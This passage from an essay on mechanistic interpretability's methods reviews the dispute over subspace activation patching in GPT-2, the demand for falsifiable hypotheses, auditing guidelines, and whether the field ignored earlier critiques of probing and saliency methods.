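Their example is neuron h₃ in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector only raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. But Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and stretching the vector to that length restores the full effect, as it also does for the misleading direction. So the example shows that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in a network this small, but not that it rejects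 good ones.

Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the patch in GPT-2's block changed at most 4.2% of answers, compared with around 85% in some of their own work. They saw this as a failure to find any structure, rather than evidence of misleading structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that removes nearly half of the model's preference is important even if it seldom changes the answer. Wu and colleagues' objection also applies less to the experiments on facts, where the patches did change the model's answers.

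Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. Patching the direction affects which name GPT-2 outputs, which may be enough for someone who wants to control the model. But this doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses that direction to keep track of the names, and the result for the whole block is strong evidence that it doesn't.

### Falsifiable hypotheses

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos had warned about such inferences in a 2020 paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Lee and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that researchers too often used heat maps and visualizations to build intuition without stating a hypothesis that an experiment could prove wrong. Geirhos and colleagues quote three assumptions that Leavitt and Morcos thought visualizing a neuron encourages: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a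 distinct part of the task, and that its behaviour represents the network's.

The BERT study shows why a clear hypothesis is useful. The claim that neuron 221 "seems to be about songs" is too vague to refute easily, whereas the claim that it responds more to questions about songs than to other sentences, whatever the source, gives a prediction to test on each new dataset.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues revived the demand and applied it to people who want to use interpretability to evaluate models. They think causal methods meet it better than heat maps do, but only weakly or moderately, partly because more than one explanation may fit the result of an intervention.

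One of their examples is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine. Suppose a neuron causes this choice, and every doctor in the test sentences is a man. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the translation biased, or it might detect men, which would not. Ablating the neuron would give the same result either way. To tell which it detects, researchers need sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs.

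Lan and colleagues want to turn such lessons into guidelines for auditing studies. They recommend testing explanations on new datasets and altered inputs, to catch those that look right but fail on other data. They also recommend random samples and reports of negative results to counter hand-picked examples, along with comparisons to random models and causal tests. These recommendations would have caught the problem with neuron 221, but the subspace patch was already a causal test, so the guidelines need to say more about what such a test requires. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines are still too general. They propose a public platform where researchers could refine them and post replications, failed experiments and criticism, much of which now gets lost in chat servers and social media threads. The platform's value would depend on whether enough people took part.

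### The charge of rediscovery

Critics argue that mechanistic interpretability researchers could have avoided many of these problems by reading earlier work. Stephen Casper, a prominent critic, wrote *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of forum posts that includes *EIS II*. Lan and colleagues cite the series for its call for engineering rigour and its criticism of cherry-picked results. Others on the forums go further, saying that the field took a new name to distance itself from discredited methods, then repeated the same mistakes while ignoring research from outside its community.

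Saphra and Wiegreffe give the most detailed history. They report that several computational linguists complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research, including direct precedents and better baselines. The two communities also repeated the same arguments, such as whether a correlation between a neuron and a concept means anything without an intervention. Reading lists in popular guides for newcomers often began in 2021 or 2022, which would have left out most of the earlier debates.

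This is good evidence that people ignored earlier work, although much of it comes from social media posts and Wiegreffe took part in the attention dispute. The paper that Belinkov criticised was about reading and controlling high-level representations, an approach that AI Frontiers recommends as an alternative to mechanistic work. So people who study circuits weren't the only ones who overlooked earlier research.

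AI Frontiers argues more broadly that feature visualization, saliency maps, the BERT study and SAEs caused excitement and then failed to last. These failures all began with persuasive examples. But it is odd to count saliency maps against mechanistic interpretability, which began partly as an alternative to them.

Defenders of the field reply that its researchers ask different questions. A heat map over a sentence describes the input, whereas patching an attention head tests what that head contributes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that mechanistic researchers defended their detailed explanations as giving deeper insight into models, and that the conflict eventually led the two communities to learn from each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that newer studies of attention patterns more often include causal tests. But computational linguists had used interventions before the mechanistic researchers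 arrived, so interventions can't be what makes the field distinctive.

A better defence is that the field's own members found many of the faults. Nanda is one of its best-known researchers, and Makelov and Lange did their work in a programme that trains people for AI safety research. In the dispute over subspace patching, they urged caution about a method that came mainly from academics at Stanford, which is close to the reverse of the usual charge.

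### Which papers cited the earlier warnings

Reference lists offer a rough check on whether people knew about the earlier criticism.

| Paper | Date | Earlier critiques it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Wiegreffe and Pinter | August 2019 | Jain and Wallace, Lipton, Rudin |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | April 2021 | None of the critiques named in this table |
| Geirhos and colleagues | June 2023 | Adebayo and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos |
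| Makelov and colleagues | November 2023 | Lipton, Adebayo and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues |
| Lee and colleagues | 2026 | Leavitt and Morcos |
| Lan and colleagues | 2026 | Adebayo and colleagues, Casper |

The clearest omission is in the BERT study, whose authors worked at Google Research and weren't part of the forum community. The 2024 conference version of the study by Geirhos and colleagues leaves out the BERT study, although both are about what activates a neuron most. The paper by Makelov and colleagues, which belongs most clearly to mechanistic interpretability, draws on more earlier warnings than the others and has a section on them. Later critiques, including *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, have cited it.

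These lists are evidence that the field's critics knew about earlier criticism. They are much weaker evidence about other researchers, because people who write about misleading methods have a reason to look up previous examples. The charge of rediscovery is mainly about papers that introduce or apply a method. A fairer test would be to take a random sample of papers that label neurons or latents from their top-activating texts, then count how many cite the BERT study and how many check their labels on a second dataset. The second count matters more, because researchers can cite a warning without acting on it.
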